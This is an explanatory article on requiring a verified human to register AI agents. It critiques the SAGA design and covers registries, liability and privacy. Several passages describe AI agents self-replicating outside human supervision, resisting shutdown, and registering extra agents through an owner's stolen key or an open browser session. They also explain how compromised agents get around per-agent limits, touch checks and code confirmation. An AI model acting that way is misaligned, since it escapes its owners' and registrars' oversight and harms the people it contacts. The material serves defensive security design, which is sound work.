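# Requiring a verified human before an AI agent can be registered

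## What registering an AI agent means and where the human requirement comes from

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Registering an agent means entering it in a registry, a record that other systems check before dealing with it. Some registries accept a new agent only from a verified human, someone the registry or an outside service has confirmed is a living person. This rule is meant to prevent software from registering more software with no person responsible.

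*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) is a security design from Northeastern University that states the rule explicitly. In its everyday example of an agent at work, Alice wants to meet Bob, so her calendar agent contacts his. The agents agree on a time, and Alice's agent uses an e-mail tool to send confirmations to both people. A large language model does the planning. Alice is the agent's owner, which means that she sets its tasks and it acts under her authority.

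### What a registry holds

Bob's agent has never dealt with Alice's. Before it gives away Bob's free afternoons, it needs some way to establish whose agent is calling. The registry supplies one. The body that runs a registry and decides who may add entries is the registrar, which Syros and colleagues call the Provider. In their design Alice's entry would hold:

- an identifier, which joins her e-mail address to a name she picks, such as alice@domain.com:calendar_agent;
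- her own user identifier, which marks her as the owner;
- a network address, made up of the device name, internet address and port;
- the agent's public keys, with which anyone can check a signature that the agent makes with the matching private keys, which it keeps to itself;
- permissions, in the form of a contact policy. One rule might let any calendar agent at company.com collect up to ten one-time keys, each of which starts one round of contact.

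Permissions can cover much more than who may call whom. When Estonia announced official identity codes for AI agents in June 2026, its government's statement *Prime Minister Michal* (2026) gave as examples an agent that may only view data, one that may draw up a payment, and one that may act only within a financial limit.

Registering an AI agent is most like registering a company. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, starts with the example of a bank considering a loan to a small company. Rather than take the applicant's word, the bank looks the company up in the state's register and contacts the managers listed there. An agent has no manager to meet and no signature to notarise, so the paper proposes a public registry that stores each agent's cryptographic key with a record of who owns the agent. Anyone dealing with the agent can then check its digital signature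 against the stored key in milliseconds.

A registry also has to handle problems that arise after registration. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares how five registries prove that an agent is the one it claims to be, show that nobody has altered its advertised abilities, and let others withdraw access when they no longer trust it. Withdrawing access is called revocation, which means cancelling an entry or a credential (a key, token or signed statement that proves an identity or a permission) so that others stop accepting it.

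*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest let agents use a human's credentials. If six agents share one key, a log that records only the key cannot show which of them acted.

A registry entry identifies an agent less precisely than its name suggests, though. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority someone has delegated to it. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and all of them might be called "Alice's calendar agent".

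Registration gives an AI agent a person who answers for it, which an identifier alone does not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, says that an identifier establishes that an agent was involved in something, while registration also ties the agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. The strength of the link to that person depends on what the registrar checked about them.

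### Five checks that are easy to confuse

"Alice stands behind this agent" can mean at least five different things, and a registrar can establish any one of them without the others.

**Authentication** checks that whoever is logging in controls a given account or key. Passwords do this, as does OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service accept another's confirmation that a user has logged in. Neither establishes who or what is logging in. A script could open an email account in the name of Alice, choose a password and register a calendar agent, and every login would succeed. But no living person would be behind the account, the script might run fifty more like it, no court could find this "Alice", and nobody would have agreed to be represented by the agent.

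**Human verification** is a check that a living person, not software, is behind an account, for instance through a short live video of a face. If a stranger trying to get into Alice's account passes the video test but can't produce her password, the registrar has good evidence that the stranger is human. It still doesn't know who the stranger is, or whether they have already passed the same test under another name.

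**A uniqueness check**, also called proof of personhood, is meant to establish that one person has not enrolled twice. It defends against the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities. Some checks use biometrics, such as an iris scan that the service compares with those already on file. Others rely on people who know and vouch for one another. Comparing biometrics does not by itself show that an applicant is human, because a computer-generated face that matches nobody on file would count as new. Even a sound uniqueness check need not reveal the person's name.

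Proof of personhood does not show how many agents a person runs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between agents and blockchains, notes that such proof does not transfer to software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Alice could prove that she is one person and still run four hundred calendar agents. The paper suggests some possible substitutes for agents (fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from the operator, a deposit the operator would forfeit) but treats the problem as unsolved.

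**Legal identity** links an account to a person or organisation that the state recognises and a court could hold liable. A valid identity document does not prove who submitted it. A thief could use a scan of Alice's genuine passport to register five accounts without her knowledge, and could have a program submit it each time. Companies also have legal identity, so a registry that requires a "legal person" will accept a company, not only a human. Otsuka and colleagues found no legal personhood for agents anywhere they looked; any standing an agent has comes from a person or an organisation.

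On November 12, 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let people register an "agent code" linking them to software that acts for them, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The plan does not make agents legal persons, despite some of the headlines. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes it as an extension of the country's existing identity and delegation systems. The earlier draft had drawn heavy criticism, much of it about authentication. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Ansper wanted agents to log in and sign at a level comparable to the national ID card. Without that, the register could list the right citizen, but a service would still have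 little assurance that the agent calling it was that citizen's.

**Consent to a particular agent** means that Alice agreed to let this agent, with these permissions, act for her. She can consent without any of the other checks. For example, she can install the calendar agent on her laptop and tell it to manage her diary without ever opening an account with a registrar.

The reverse case, in which the first four checks pass but the human hasn't consented, should worry a designer more. Suppose Alice has logged in, passed the face test, enrolled only once and shown her passport. A software agent on her laptop then uses her open session to register a second agent without her knowledge. Some systems therefore require consent as a separate step. In one procedure from WorkOS, a company that sells login software, the agent must ask its user for consent before it asserts the user's identity to a service.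 It then obtains a signed statement specific to that service, and the agent's provider can revoke the arrangement later.

### The rule as SAGA states it

Syros and colleagues base SAGA's security guarantees on several assumptions, including that only authenticated human users may register agents. When a user opens an account, before any agent is involved, an outside identity service certifies to the registrar that the user is human. The paper calls the human-only rule crucial, because the protocol keeps its integrity only by "preventing autonomous agents from registering other agents without human oversight". In the slides for their conference talk, also titled *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) say the outside check is meant to prevent "agent self-onboarding".

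Syros and colleagues draw on an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, for the requirements that agents have unique identities and that users keep control of them for as long as the agents operate. They also cite experiments in which agents copied themselves. To provide this oversight, their design requires a user to install and register each agent and lets the user switch it off. An agent cannot get an account of its own.

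The rule requires the first two of the five checks. The identifier is an e-mail address, so the user need not give a legal name. There is some evidence of consent because the user signs each agent's details with a personal key, but the signature shows the user's agreement only if nothing else on their laptop can use that key. To cover this, SAGA also assumes that user credentials are not compromised.

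Uniqueness is the weakest guarantee. The SAGA paper reports that the system prevents Sybil attacks because every agent must be registered and have a unique identifier. This stops two agents from sharing a name, but it doesn't stop one person from opening several accounts with different e-mail addresses, or registering many agents under one account.

Syros and colleagues built the system and ran eight attacks against it, but they did not measure how often software would get past a real identity service. In one attack, a malicious agent tries to register copies of itself, and they report that the registrar refuses because the agent cannot pass human verification. This result follows from the evaluation's assumption that no attacker can bypass human verification during registration. The formal proofs listed on the slides do not show that a human is present either. They cover the authentication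 of agent registration and of communication between agents, and the secrecy of that communication. These properties all depend on who holds which keys, so a program that held a user's key would satisfy the proofs as well as the user would.

The paper is also vague about what the outside service would be. Its example of how the registrar could verify a new user is OpenID Connect, which is a way of authenticating. An ordinary "sign in with" button based on this example would show that somebody controls an account elsewhere, but it would include a human check only if the company behind that account had done one. The published code may not clarify this. In an unofficial mirror of the instructions that Syros and colleagues wrote for the code, the sample registration takes an e-mail address and a password and shows no outside check, and a single scripted command can register a user and that user's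 agents together.

This is normal for a research prototype, and stating the assumption openly is good practice, but SAGA therefore cannot serve as evidence that human checks keep agents out. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents whose owners have died, has the same dependency. It states that requiring every agent to have a human owner is only as strong as the personhood check behind it, and that agents are getting better at passing such checks.

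Other designs do not require a verified human before registration. WorkOS also documents a procedure in which the agent starts the registration itself and can begin useful work immediately, with a person claiming it later. SAGA would not register that agent without a verified human.

### Kinds of registry

A reader may come across three kinds of registry. Anyone can search public directories, such as the MCP Registry, which lists the servers through which agents reach tools and data. Its publishers must log in with an account at the code-hosting site GitHub, which authenticates them but doesn't check whether they are human. Company directories, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, cover the agents inside an organisation that already knows its staff. Blockchain registries follow standards such as ERC-8004 on Ethereum and keep entries on a shared ledger that no single registrar controls. *Toward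 Web 4.0* finds that no current standard for blockchain registries guarantees that two registered agents belong to two different operators.

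## Why agents should not register other agents, and the case against the rule

The case for a human-only rule like SAGA's rests on at least four separate claims about a registry that follows it:

- an investigator can trace a harmful act to a person;
- someone has the authority to switch the agent off;
- one party cannot pose as many;
- the number of registered agents cannot outrun human attention.

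Checking that Alice is human does not establish any of these by itself. Each one needs something more from the registry.

### Tracing a harmful act to a person

Suppose Alice's calendar agent floods Bob's with ten thousand meeting requests. Bob's agent has the sender's public key, the registry links that key to Alice's account, and the registrar has some evidence that a living person opened the account. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), a later security paper that describes SAGA, says that users are registered to provide this link to a human. If Alice's agent had registered a second agent, and that agent a third, tracing the third agent's registration might lead only to a piece of software.

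Even if agents could register other agents, a registry could record which agent registered which, and an investigator could follow the entries back to the verified human who registered the first one. Banning agents from registering agents is simpler, though, because one missing entry in a long chain would prevent investigators from tracing any agent below it to that person.

The record must also connect the act to the agent. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when an AI app offers to speed up his internet connection. The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The logs show that an agent with a particular build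 number approved the routing, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist. A registry would help only if that agent had signed its decision with a registered key.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a log entry is useful for attribution only if something reliably ties it to the agent that produced it. On the open internet, where no single body issues identities, an agent that cheats can return under a new identity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out that anyone who uses agents risks liability for them and so, other things equal, would prefer the agents' acts to be hard to trace.

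Finding Alice does not settle whether she has to pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. If a fault in the underlying model caused Alice's agent to do harm, the registry would list Alice and not the company that trained the model. A registry entry does not establish fault, but the rule gives an investigator a useful place to start.

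### Authority to switch the agent off

In SAGA, Alice can uninstall her agent or deactivate its entry, after which other agents can no longer find it through the registry. Other users cannot deactivate it. Bob can block it from contacting his own agent, but if Alice is on a ten-hour flight, her agent can keep bothering everyone else. The rule still helps, because an agent registered by another agent might have no person who can uninstall or deactivate it.

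A person with the authority to stop an agent may not be able to stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* draws on the legal scholar Noam Kolt to explain why shutting down an agent can be hard. The agent may be doing work that is expensive to interrupt, it may resist, and someone may have to deal separately with each of its sub-agents (agents it has started to do parts of its work).

Self-replication makes this worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including the model's weights and the software that runs it, on other machines without human supervision. An agent could do all of this without using a registry. Reid and colleagues describe how such copies could keep running after the task ends, even when the organisation believes it has shut them down. The copies' acts would still be attributable to that organisation,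 but nobody there would be watching them, and being able to trace an agent doesn't ensure that anyone can stop it.

An owner can cancel an agent's standing with others. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a scheme in which cancelling an agent's credential also cancels every credential derived from it, so its sub-agents lose their authority too. A copy that the agent made outside the scheme has no derived credential to cancel. It can keep running, but services that check the registry would turn it away.

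### Stopping one party from posing as many

A Sybil attack works wherever people or programs treat the number of agents as evidence. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one party registers four identities. Three of them report good dealings with the fourth, so an agent that looks up the fourth sees what appears to be a trader with several satisfied customers. Reid and colleagues also cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 humans behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

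A human check would have made each new account harder to create, but a person who passed it could still have registered all four identities in the example. Reid and colleagues propose two controls that would do more. The first limits each person to one root credential, the master credential on which that person's agents depend. The second links every agent to its owner in a way other agents can see. A reputation system could then ignore praise from agents that share an owner.

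A visible link between each agent and the human behind it matters as much as the limit on credentials. If the registrar knows that Alice is behind four hundred agents but nobody else can find out, those agents still look like four hundred independent parties. If everyone can see the link, she can run all of them without misleading anybody.

Neither control helps when an attacker takes over agents that other people registered honestly. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du on debates among agents, in which a compromised minority argued confidently and pulled the rest towards the attacker's chosen conclusion. Every agent in such a group could be genuinely registered, each to a different owner.

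### Keeping the numbers within human attention

The rule seems most powerful as a limit on how fast the number of agents can grow. If every agent could register two more each day, the population would triple daily, and one agent would become 3^10 = 59,049 after ten days. If each registration instead took five minutes of a person's time, one person working eight hours a day could register 96 agents a day, or 960 in ten days.

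| End of day | Agents, if agents register each other | Registrations one person could complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 96 |
| 4 | 81 | 384 |
| 5 | 243 | 480 |
| 6 | 729 | 576 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 768 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 960 |

The person is ahead for five days and then falls behind for good. On the tenth day alone, the agents would make 39,366 registrations, a full day's work for 411 people. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If registration took one minute instead of five, the person could complete 4,800 in ten days, and the agents would pass that total on the eighth day.

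Computing time would not slow the growth much. When Syros and colleagues timed their system, the registrar's share of the work took about 213 milliseconds per agent. At that speed, a registrar handling one request at a time could register all 59,048 new agents in about three and a half hours. Nearly all of the delay comes from the five minutes of human time.

However, this limit holds only if a human has to act to register each agent. SAGA checks for a human once, when the user opens an account. After that, registering an agent takes the account's password and signatures from the user's key. A program with the password and the key could register agents as fast as the registrar could process them. The limit therefore depends on user credentials staying safe, which SAGA assumes, rather than on the human check.

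A registrar could repeat the check for every agent, or cap the number of agents per person. Repeating the check means that registering more agents again takes more human time, but it guarantees only that someone spent the time. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how people with too much to review defer to the machine, tire of deciding, stop paying attention and eventually approve by reflex. By the ninetieth registration of the day, a person is probably not giving each one five minutes of thought.

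The bound also applies only to registry entries, not to running software. In SAGA, an unregistered copy can operate using its parent's keys and identity. Syros and colleagues count this as a protection, because the copy can do no more than its parent was allowed to do. But it means 960 entries could stand for far more than 960 programs.

### Thin and thick identity

All four claims rest on the assumption that the way to govern an agent is through its owner. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think this is necessary but will not be enough. They call tying every AI action to a human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. A registry that requires a verified human is a tool for thin identification. "Thick" identification means telling AI agents apart from one another, as lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals.

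Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give some practical reasons for wanting more than owner liability. The owner may be dead, abroad, impossible to find or too poor to pay damages. But they put more weight on the argument that, even when the owner is alive, solvent and in court, the owner often could not have predicted everything the agent would do, and watching its every step would have cost more than the agent saved. They compare this to a law that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Sometimes the company should pay, because a manager ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it, but usually the employee is the one who knows what is about to happen and can stop it without effort.

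One view is that the law should be able to impose consequences on the agents themselves, which requires knowing where one agent ends and the next begins. Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the difficulty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second, and telling the situations apart requires knowing what the twins want.

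A registry entry doesn't show which agents share a goal. Two entries with different keys might belong to copies of one agent pursuing the same goal, and a single entry might cover a group of sub-agents with conflicting goals. As a remedy, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs.

How much this weakens the case for the rule depends on whether sanctions would work on software. The three argue that they would, because an agent that adjusts its plans when a tool is slow or expensive should also adjust when the law penalizes a plan, whether or not the agent is conscious. Their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, is some evidence for this, but a model that reacts to payoffs in a simulation may not react to the prospect of a fine two years later.

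Strict liability would also put more pressure on owners without sanctioning agents. An owner would pay for the harm an agent does even if the owner was careful, so someone who cannot control an agent would have a reason not to run it. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability as an open question and warns that it could discourage people from using agents unless they have a way to manage and insure the risk. With or without strict liability, a court needs to know who the owner is, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib agree that finding the person in charge comes first.

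### Objections to the rule

*Toward Web 4.0* describes ERC-8126, an Ethereum standard that, like WorkOS, does without the rule and lets agents register themselves. It provides for several layers of verification and a risk score from 0 to 100. A relying service (one that consults the registry to decide whom to admit) could use the score to turn away a dangerous agent before it did any harm, which a check on the owner would not achieve. But if an agent with a good score empties someone's account, the score doesn't identify anyone the victim could sue or ask to switch the agent off.

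A more practical objection is that useful systems start sub-agents constantly. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cite a claim by the developer of Kimi K2.5 that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. At five minutes each, registering 100 sub-agents would take a person eight hours and twenty minutes, probably longer than the task itself.

One reply is that the rule restricts who can make registry entries, not who can start a program. Sub-agents can work under the entry of the agent that started them, and that agent's owner answers for all of them. But outsiders then can't tell one sub-agent from another.

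*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and drops the requirement that a human register each agent. Agents multiply too fast for people to approve each one, so a person decides in advance whether an agent may create others, how many, and for how many generations. The system then registers each new agent automatically beneath its parent. The paper compares this to an old common-law principle that someone acting for another may delegate the job only with that person's consent, which can be given in advance. If Alice allowed each agent two sub-agents in its lifetime and stopped the chain after two generations, the growth example would end with seven agents instead of 59,049. Software would make the entries, which SAGA forbids, but a human would still have set the limits. This seems the better arrangement for systems that depend on sub-agents, provided that the agents cannot change the limits themselves.

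Another objection is that the named person may have no real control over the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib observe that a user can in principle review every step an agent takes, but most software engineers let it finish and step in only if they dislike the result. If people who understand the technology do this, someone using a calendar agent is unlikely to be more vigilant.

*Law at the Speed of AI* replies that a person can control an agent without watching it. An investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares can fairly be held responsible for trades within those limits, even while asleep. This argument is persuasive for anything the owner can specify, such as a spending limit, but less so for things nobody thought to write down. The paper itself discusses Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online business profitably through dubious practices. Neither a cap on the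 value of each deal nor a list of approved trading partners would stop that agent from setting prices that mislead customers. The named person answers for the agent in such a case without having controlled it, so a registrar should not present the name on an entry as proof that someone is supervising the agent.

The rule also fits organisations badly. Syros and colleagues designed SAGA for agents on people's own devices, where the same person registers the agent, uses it and benefits from it. When a hospital runs an agent, an employee may fill in the form, but the hospital sets the agent's task and has the money to pay for its mistakes. Registering the agent to the employee would put the liability on the wrong party, and registering it to the hospital alone might leave no individual responsible for switching it off. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests recording both, so that a government department's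 agents, for instance, trace to the department and to an accountable official. The human check would then show only that a person made the registration, and the registrar would still need evidence that this person had authority to act for the organisation. Singapore's Corppass already records who may act for a company or other entity.

Privacy is harder to deal with. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) worries that identifying agents will let different services link one person's activities. Requests to an agent can reveal more than web browsing because they include the person's aims and constraints. Flanagan's example is someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. SAGA puts the owner's e-mail address in each agent's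 identifier, and Syros and colleagues accept that the registrar may try to learn from the traffic it can observe, including who asks to contact whom.

Flanagan notes that a service can often establish that an agent has authority to do something without learning who granted it. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise proposes a public record that leaves out personal names. Both ideas help, but services can still link activities if the same identifier appears everywhere. The defence against Sybil attacks also depends on others being able to see that several agents share an owner, which is the kind of link that worries Flanagan. A designer can limit the damage by showing the link only within a single service, but this would miss someone who poses as many people across several services.

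## Registering the person and then the agent, step by step

SAGA splits registration into two procedures. Alice first opens an account with the registrar, and an outside service checks that she is human. She can then register her calendar agent, and any later agents, under that account. Syros and colleagues describe both procedures in enough detail to show where a person has to take part and where software could act alone.

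### Opening the account

1. Alice chooses an identifier, which is her e-mail address (alice@domain.com), and a secret passphrase.
2. Her computer generates a pair of signing keys. She keeps the private key and sends the public one to a certificate authority, an organisation that signs statements about which key belongs to whom. The authority gives her a certificate linking the key to her e-mail address.
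3. She obtains the registrar's certificate from the same authority, checks it, and opens an encrypted connection to the registrar.
4. Over this connection she sends her identifier, passphrase and certificate.
5. The registrar asks an outside identity service to verify her. If the service confirms her and nobody has an account under that address, the registrar accepts her.
6. The registrar stores her certificate and a hash of her passphrase (a scrambled version, good for checking a later login but hard to reverse), then sends her a confirmation.

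Only the identity service's check requires a living person. A script could complete every other step, including getting the certificate, which the authority issues before anyone has checked whether the applicant is human.

The stored record also has no copy of the identity service's answer, no date for the check, and nothing that would let the registrar recognise Alice if she came back. An auditor reading it later would have to trust that the check happened.

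### Registering the calendar agent

1. Alice names the agent, which makes its identifier alice@domain.com:calendar_agent, and lists its device name, internet address and port.
2. Her computer generates the agent's keys: a pair for encrypted connections, which the certificate authority certifies, a long-term pair for access control, and a batch of one-time keys for first contact. She signs the agent's details with her own private key, and then signs each one-time key.
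3. She writes the agent's contact policy.
4. She logs in to the registrar with her e-mail address and passphrase.
5. She submits the agent's details, public keys, contact policy and signatures. The agent keeps its private keys.
6. The registrar checks that no other agent has the same identifier or the same network details, and that the certificate and signatures are valid.
7. The registrar stores the entry under Alice's account, signs the agent's details with its own key, and returns this countersignature to her.

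When several rules in the contact policy match a caller, the most specific one applies. Suppose Bob allows 15 one-time keys to alice@company.com:calendar_agent (the agent Alice uses at work), 10 to any calendar agent at company.com, and 25 to any agent from company.com. All three rules match Alice's work agent, so it gets 15. A caller that matches no rule gets no keys, and Bob can block a particular agent by giving it a budget of −1.

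### What the two signatures prove

Other agents rely on two signatures, one from Alice and one from the registrar. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

```
σ_Alice     = Sign[SK_U]( aid_A, ED_A, PK_A, PAC_A, PK_Prov )
σ_Registrar = Sign[SK_Prov]( aid_A, Cert_A, ED_A, PAC_A, σ_Alice )
```

The key in square brackets makes the signature, and the items in round brackets are what it covers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
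|---|---|
| SK_U | Alice's private signing key |
| SK_Prov | the registrar's private signing key |
| aid_A | the agent's identifier |
| ED_A | the agent's device name, internet address and port |
| PK_A | the agent's public key for encrypted connections |
| Cert_A | the certificate authority's certificate for PK_A |
| PAC_A | the agent's public access control key, which two agents combine with a one-time key to agree on a shared secret |
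| PK_Prov | the registrar's public key |

When Bob's agent wants to contact Alice's, the registrar sends it Alice's certificate, her agent's details and her signature. Bob's agent checks the signature against the public key in her certificate. A valid signature shows that whoever held Alice's private key approved these keys and this network address for her agent. The signature also covers the registrar's public key, so it shows that the approval was for this registrar and not another.

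If Alice's agent calls Bob's agent, it presents the registrar's countersignature, which Bob's agent checks with the registrar's public key. A valid countersignature proves that the registrar accepted an agent with exactly these details. In one attack that Syros and colleagues ran, a malicious agent presented an honest agent's countersignature. The receiving agent rejected it because the signed details did not match the caller's.

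Neither signature covers a date or the result of the human check. Bob's agent can conclude that a human was involved only if it trusts that the registrar followed its own procedure when Alice opened her account, which may have been years ago.

The contact policy is missing from both formulas too. Syros and colleagues' slides list the policy among the things that a user "specifies & signs", but the signature defined in the 2025 paper doesn't include it. The policy also covers only incoming contact, so nothing Alice signs states what the agent may do on her behalf. A registrar that wants to use her signature as evidence of consent should have her sign the permissions along with the keys.

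### The human check happens only once

None of the seven steps for registering an agent involves the identity service. If Alice passes the human check in January and wants a travel agent in March, a program with her passphrase and private key could supply everything the registrar requires. The certificate authority must certify the new agent's connection key, but SAGA's procedure doesn't require a person for that either.

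This is the main weakness of SAGA's human-only rule, which works only as long as humans alone control the passphrase and the signing key.

Syros and colleagues deal with this by assuming that nobody steals user credentials and that an attacker can register agents only under the attacker's own identity. The second assumption rules out the problem by definition. It is fair for a remote stranger, who would have to steal the key first. It is much less convincing for an agent on Alice's own laptop, and SAGA is meant for agents on personal devices, where they can use local tools and read the owner's data.

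According to the unofficial mirror of the instructions by Syros and colleagues, the published software saves the user's private key in a "keys" folder and puts each agent's working folder in the same parent directory. The experiments used agents that write and run their own Python code. Whether such an agent could open the key file depends on how strictly the computer confines it.

Alice might also willingly give the agent her passphrase and access to her key so that it can "set up whatever it needs" for a trip, and later find that it has registered three new agents in her name. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures that imply about a third of organisations already let agents work with a human's credentials. Individuals are probably no more careful.

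In the attack test closest to this problem, Syros and colleagues recorded a self-copying agent as failing at the identity check during account creation. An agent using Alice's existing account never reaches that check, so the test does not cover this problem. They also list the attack only for agents that replicate themselves, not for a legitimate agent that an attacker has taken over, which is the agent most likely to find Alice's key.

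### Malicious and compromised agents

Two of the threats that Syros and colleagues consider show how much the once-only check matters.

In one scenario, an attacker builds a malicious agent and registers it. The attacker is human, so the identity check is no obstacle. Bob's contact policy protects him at first. If the attacker persuades him to add the agent to it, the limits on each period of access still protect him. To get access, a caller gives Bob's agent a one-time key and receives a token that expires after a set time or a set number of requests. Bob can block the agent once he notices the abuse. The identity check helps only afterwards, when an investigator wants to know whose account the agent came from.

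In the other, Alice's agent is honest until a website or a tool compromises it. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* gives the real example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in June 2025. It let a malicious e-mail extract sensitive data without the user doing anything. In SAGA, if Alice's agent is compromised this way, it keeps its registered identity and can contact everyone who allows contact from it.

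SAGA limits the damage by giving out one-time keys one by one. With a budget of 15 keys and ten requests per token (the number Syros and colleagues used when timing whole tasks), Alice's work agent could send Bob's agent at most 150 requests unless Bob allowed more. That seems tolerable for a calendar, especially as Bob can block the agent after the first few requests.

But the limit applies to each agent, not each owner. Suppose the compromised agent finds Alice's passphrase and key and registers four more agents under her work account. Each needs a new name and port number but can use the same device and internet address. Each new agent falls under Bob's rule for company.com and may collect 25 one-time keys. If Bob uploaded 100 keys, the four agents could take them all, enough for 1,000 requests. Nobody else could make first contact with Bob's agent until he uploaded more. Blocking the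 original agent would not block the four new ones. Bob could write a rule that blocks everything under Alice's address, but he would first have to work out what was happening.

The limits on a compromised agent therefore depend on how well its owner's credentials are protected. The registrar could reduce the problem by counting one-time keys per owner. SAGA does not try to prevent the original compromise, and the slides list defence against prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads) as a non-goal. It is reasonable to leave that to other defences, but designers should then expect some registered agents to act against their owners, and should prevent those agents from accessing whatever is needed to register more.

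### What the evaluation covered

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on three office tasks, each with two agents working together. Calendar agents had to find a half hour that was free in both calendars and send an invitation for it. E-mail agents had to search two inboxes for receipts from a shared trip and submit one expense report with the right total. Writing agents, one representing a lawyer and the other a machine learning expert, had to write a blog post about AI and privacy. The writing test was easy to pass because the post only had to be saved under the right file name.

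All the agents completed their tasks. For the timings, Syros and colleagues assumed one agent in Asia, one in Europe and the registrar on the US west coast.

| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Time SAGA added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Expenses | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Blog post | Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

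These figures are good evidence that SAGA's security adds little delay once agents are talking to each other. Newer models would finish the tasks faster, so the delay would be a larger share of the total time, but a sixth of a second would still be hard to notice.

The figures do not include the time a person spends on registration, such as completing a face check. Syros and colleagues report that creating a user account takes the registrar 194 milliseconds, mostly for issuing a certificate and updating the registry. The total time to open an account would depend on the identity service, and might be several minutes for a person who has to find a passport.

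The later tests do not cover the human check either. According to the slides, a registry split into seven parts could support about 270 million agents at once. Syros and colleagues also checked the protocol with Verifpal and ProVerif, which search for flaws in cryptographic protocols. The modeled attacker can intercept messages and make up new ones, but cannot break the cryptography.

Syros and colleagues also did not measure how often the identity service turns away real people, or how often an agent manages to register another agent through its owner's account. A researcher could test the latter fairly easily by putting an agent on a laptop with a registered user's files, telling it to obtain a second registered agent by any means available, and counting how often it succeeds. Researchers would learn more about the human-only rule from this test than from having agents schedule meetings.

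### Three possible repairs

A registrar could involve a human again each time Alice registers an agent. Three ways of doing this differ mainly in who bears the burden and what an attacker could still try.

| Repair | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh human check for each agent | The owner's time and any fee for the service, every time | Another person may pass the check, or the owner may approve without reading |
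| A signing key in hardware that needs a touch | One device, then a touch for each agent | The touch doesn't show who pressed, or what they thought they were approving |
| A delay, with notice to the owner | Little effort, but every new agent has to wait | The owner may miss the notice |

WorkOS's *User claimed* procedure already provides a light version of a fresh check. A person claims an agent by signing in to the service and confirming a code that the agent shows them. This is quick and ties the person's confirmation to one agent. But it doesn't verify that a human confirmed the code, because an agent that controls a browser in which Alice is already signed in could enter the code itself.

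A live face check would be harder for software to pass, but it would be useful only if it confirmed that the person is the one who opened the account and tied the result to a specific agent. SAGA's record contains nothing to compare a face with, so a registrar that repeated the original check would accept any living person, including an attacker with Alice's passphrase and key. To recognize Alice, the identity service would have to keep some biometric data about her, which adds a privacy risk. To tie the result to the agent, the service could, for instance, sign the agent's identifier and public key together with the time of the check. Without that link, malicious software could wait until Alice passed a check for her travel agent and then use the result to register a different agent.

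Hardware is better suited to everyday use. A security key or a chip in a phone can store Alice's private key, never release it, and sign only when someone touches the device. A program could no longer copy the private key from a folder or register fifty agents while Alice is asleep.

Requiring a touch for each signature would be impractical without changes to SAGA, because Alice signs each one-time key separately. Registering an agent with 100 one-time keys takes 101 signatures, so she would have to touch the device 101 times, and again whenever she added more keys. Users would soon look for a way to turn the requirement off. It would be better for Alice to sign the whole batch at once, or to use a second key for routine signatures and touch the device only when adding an agent. The registrar would also need evidence that the key requiring a touch is in hardware, since SAGA's certificate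 links a key to an e-mail address but doesn't show where the key is kept.

Malicious software could still mislead the registrar by waiting until Alice is about to approve one agent with a touch, then swapping in another. A device with a small screen showing the agent's name and permissions would make this harder, if she looks at it. Because her signature does not cover the contact policy, a program with only her passphrase might still be able to change who may contact her existing agents.

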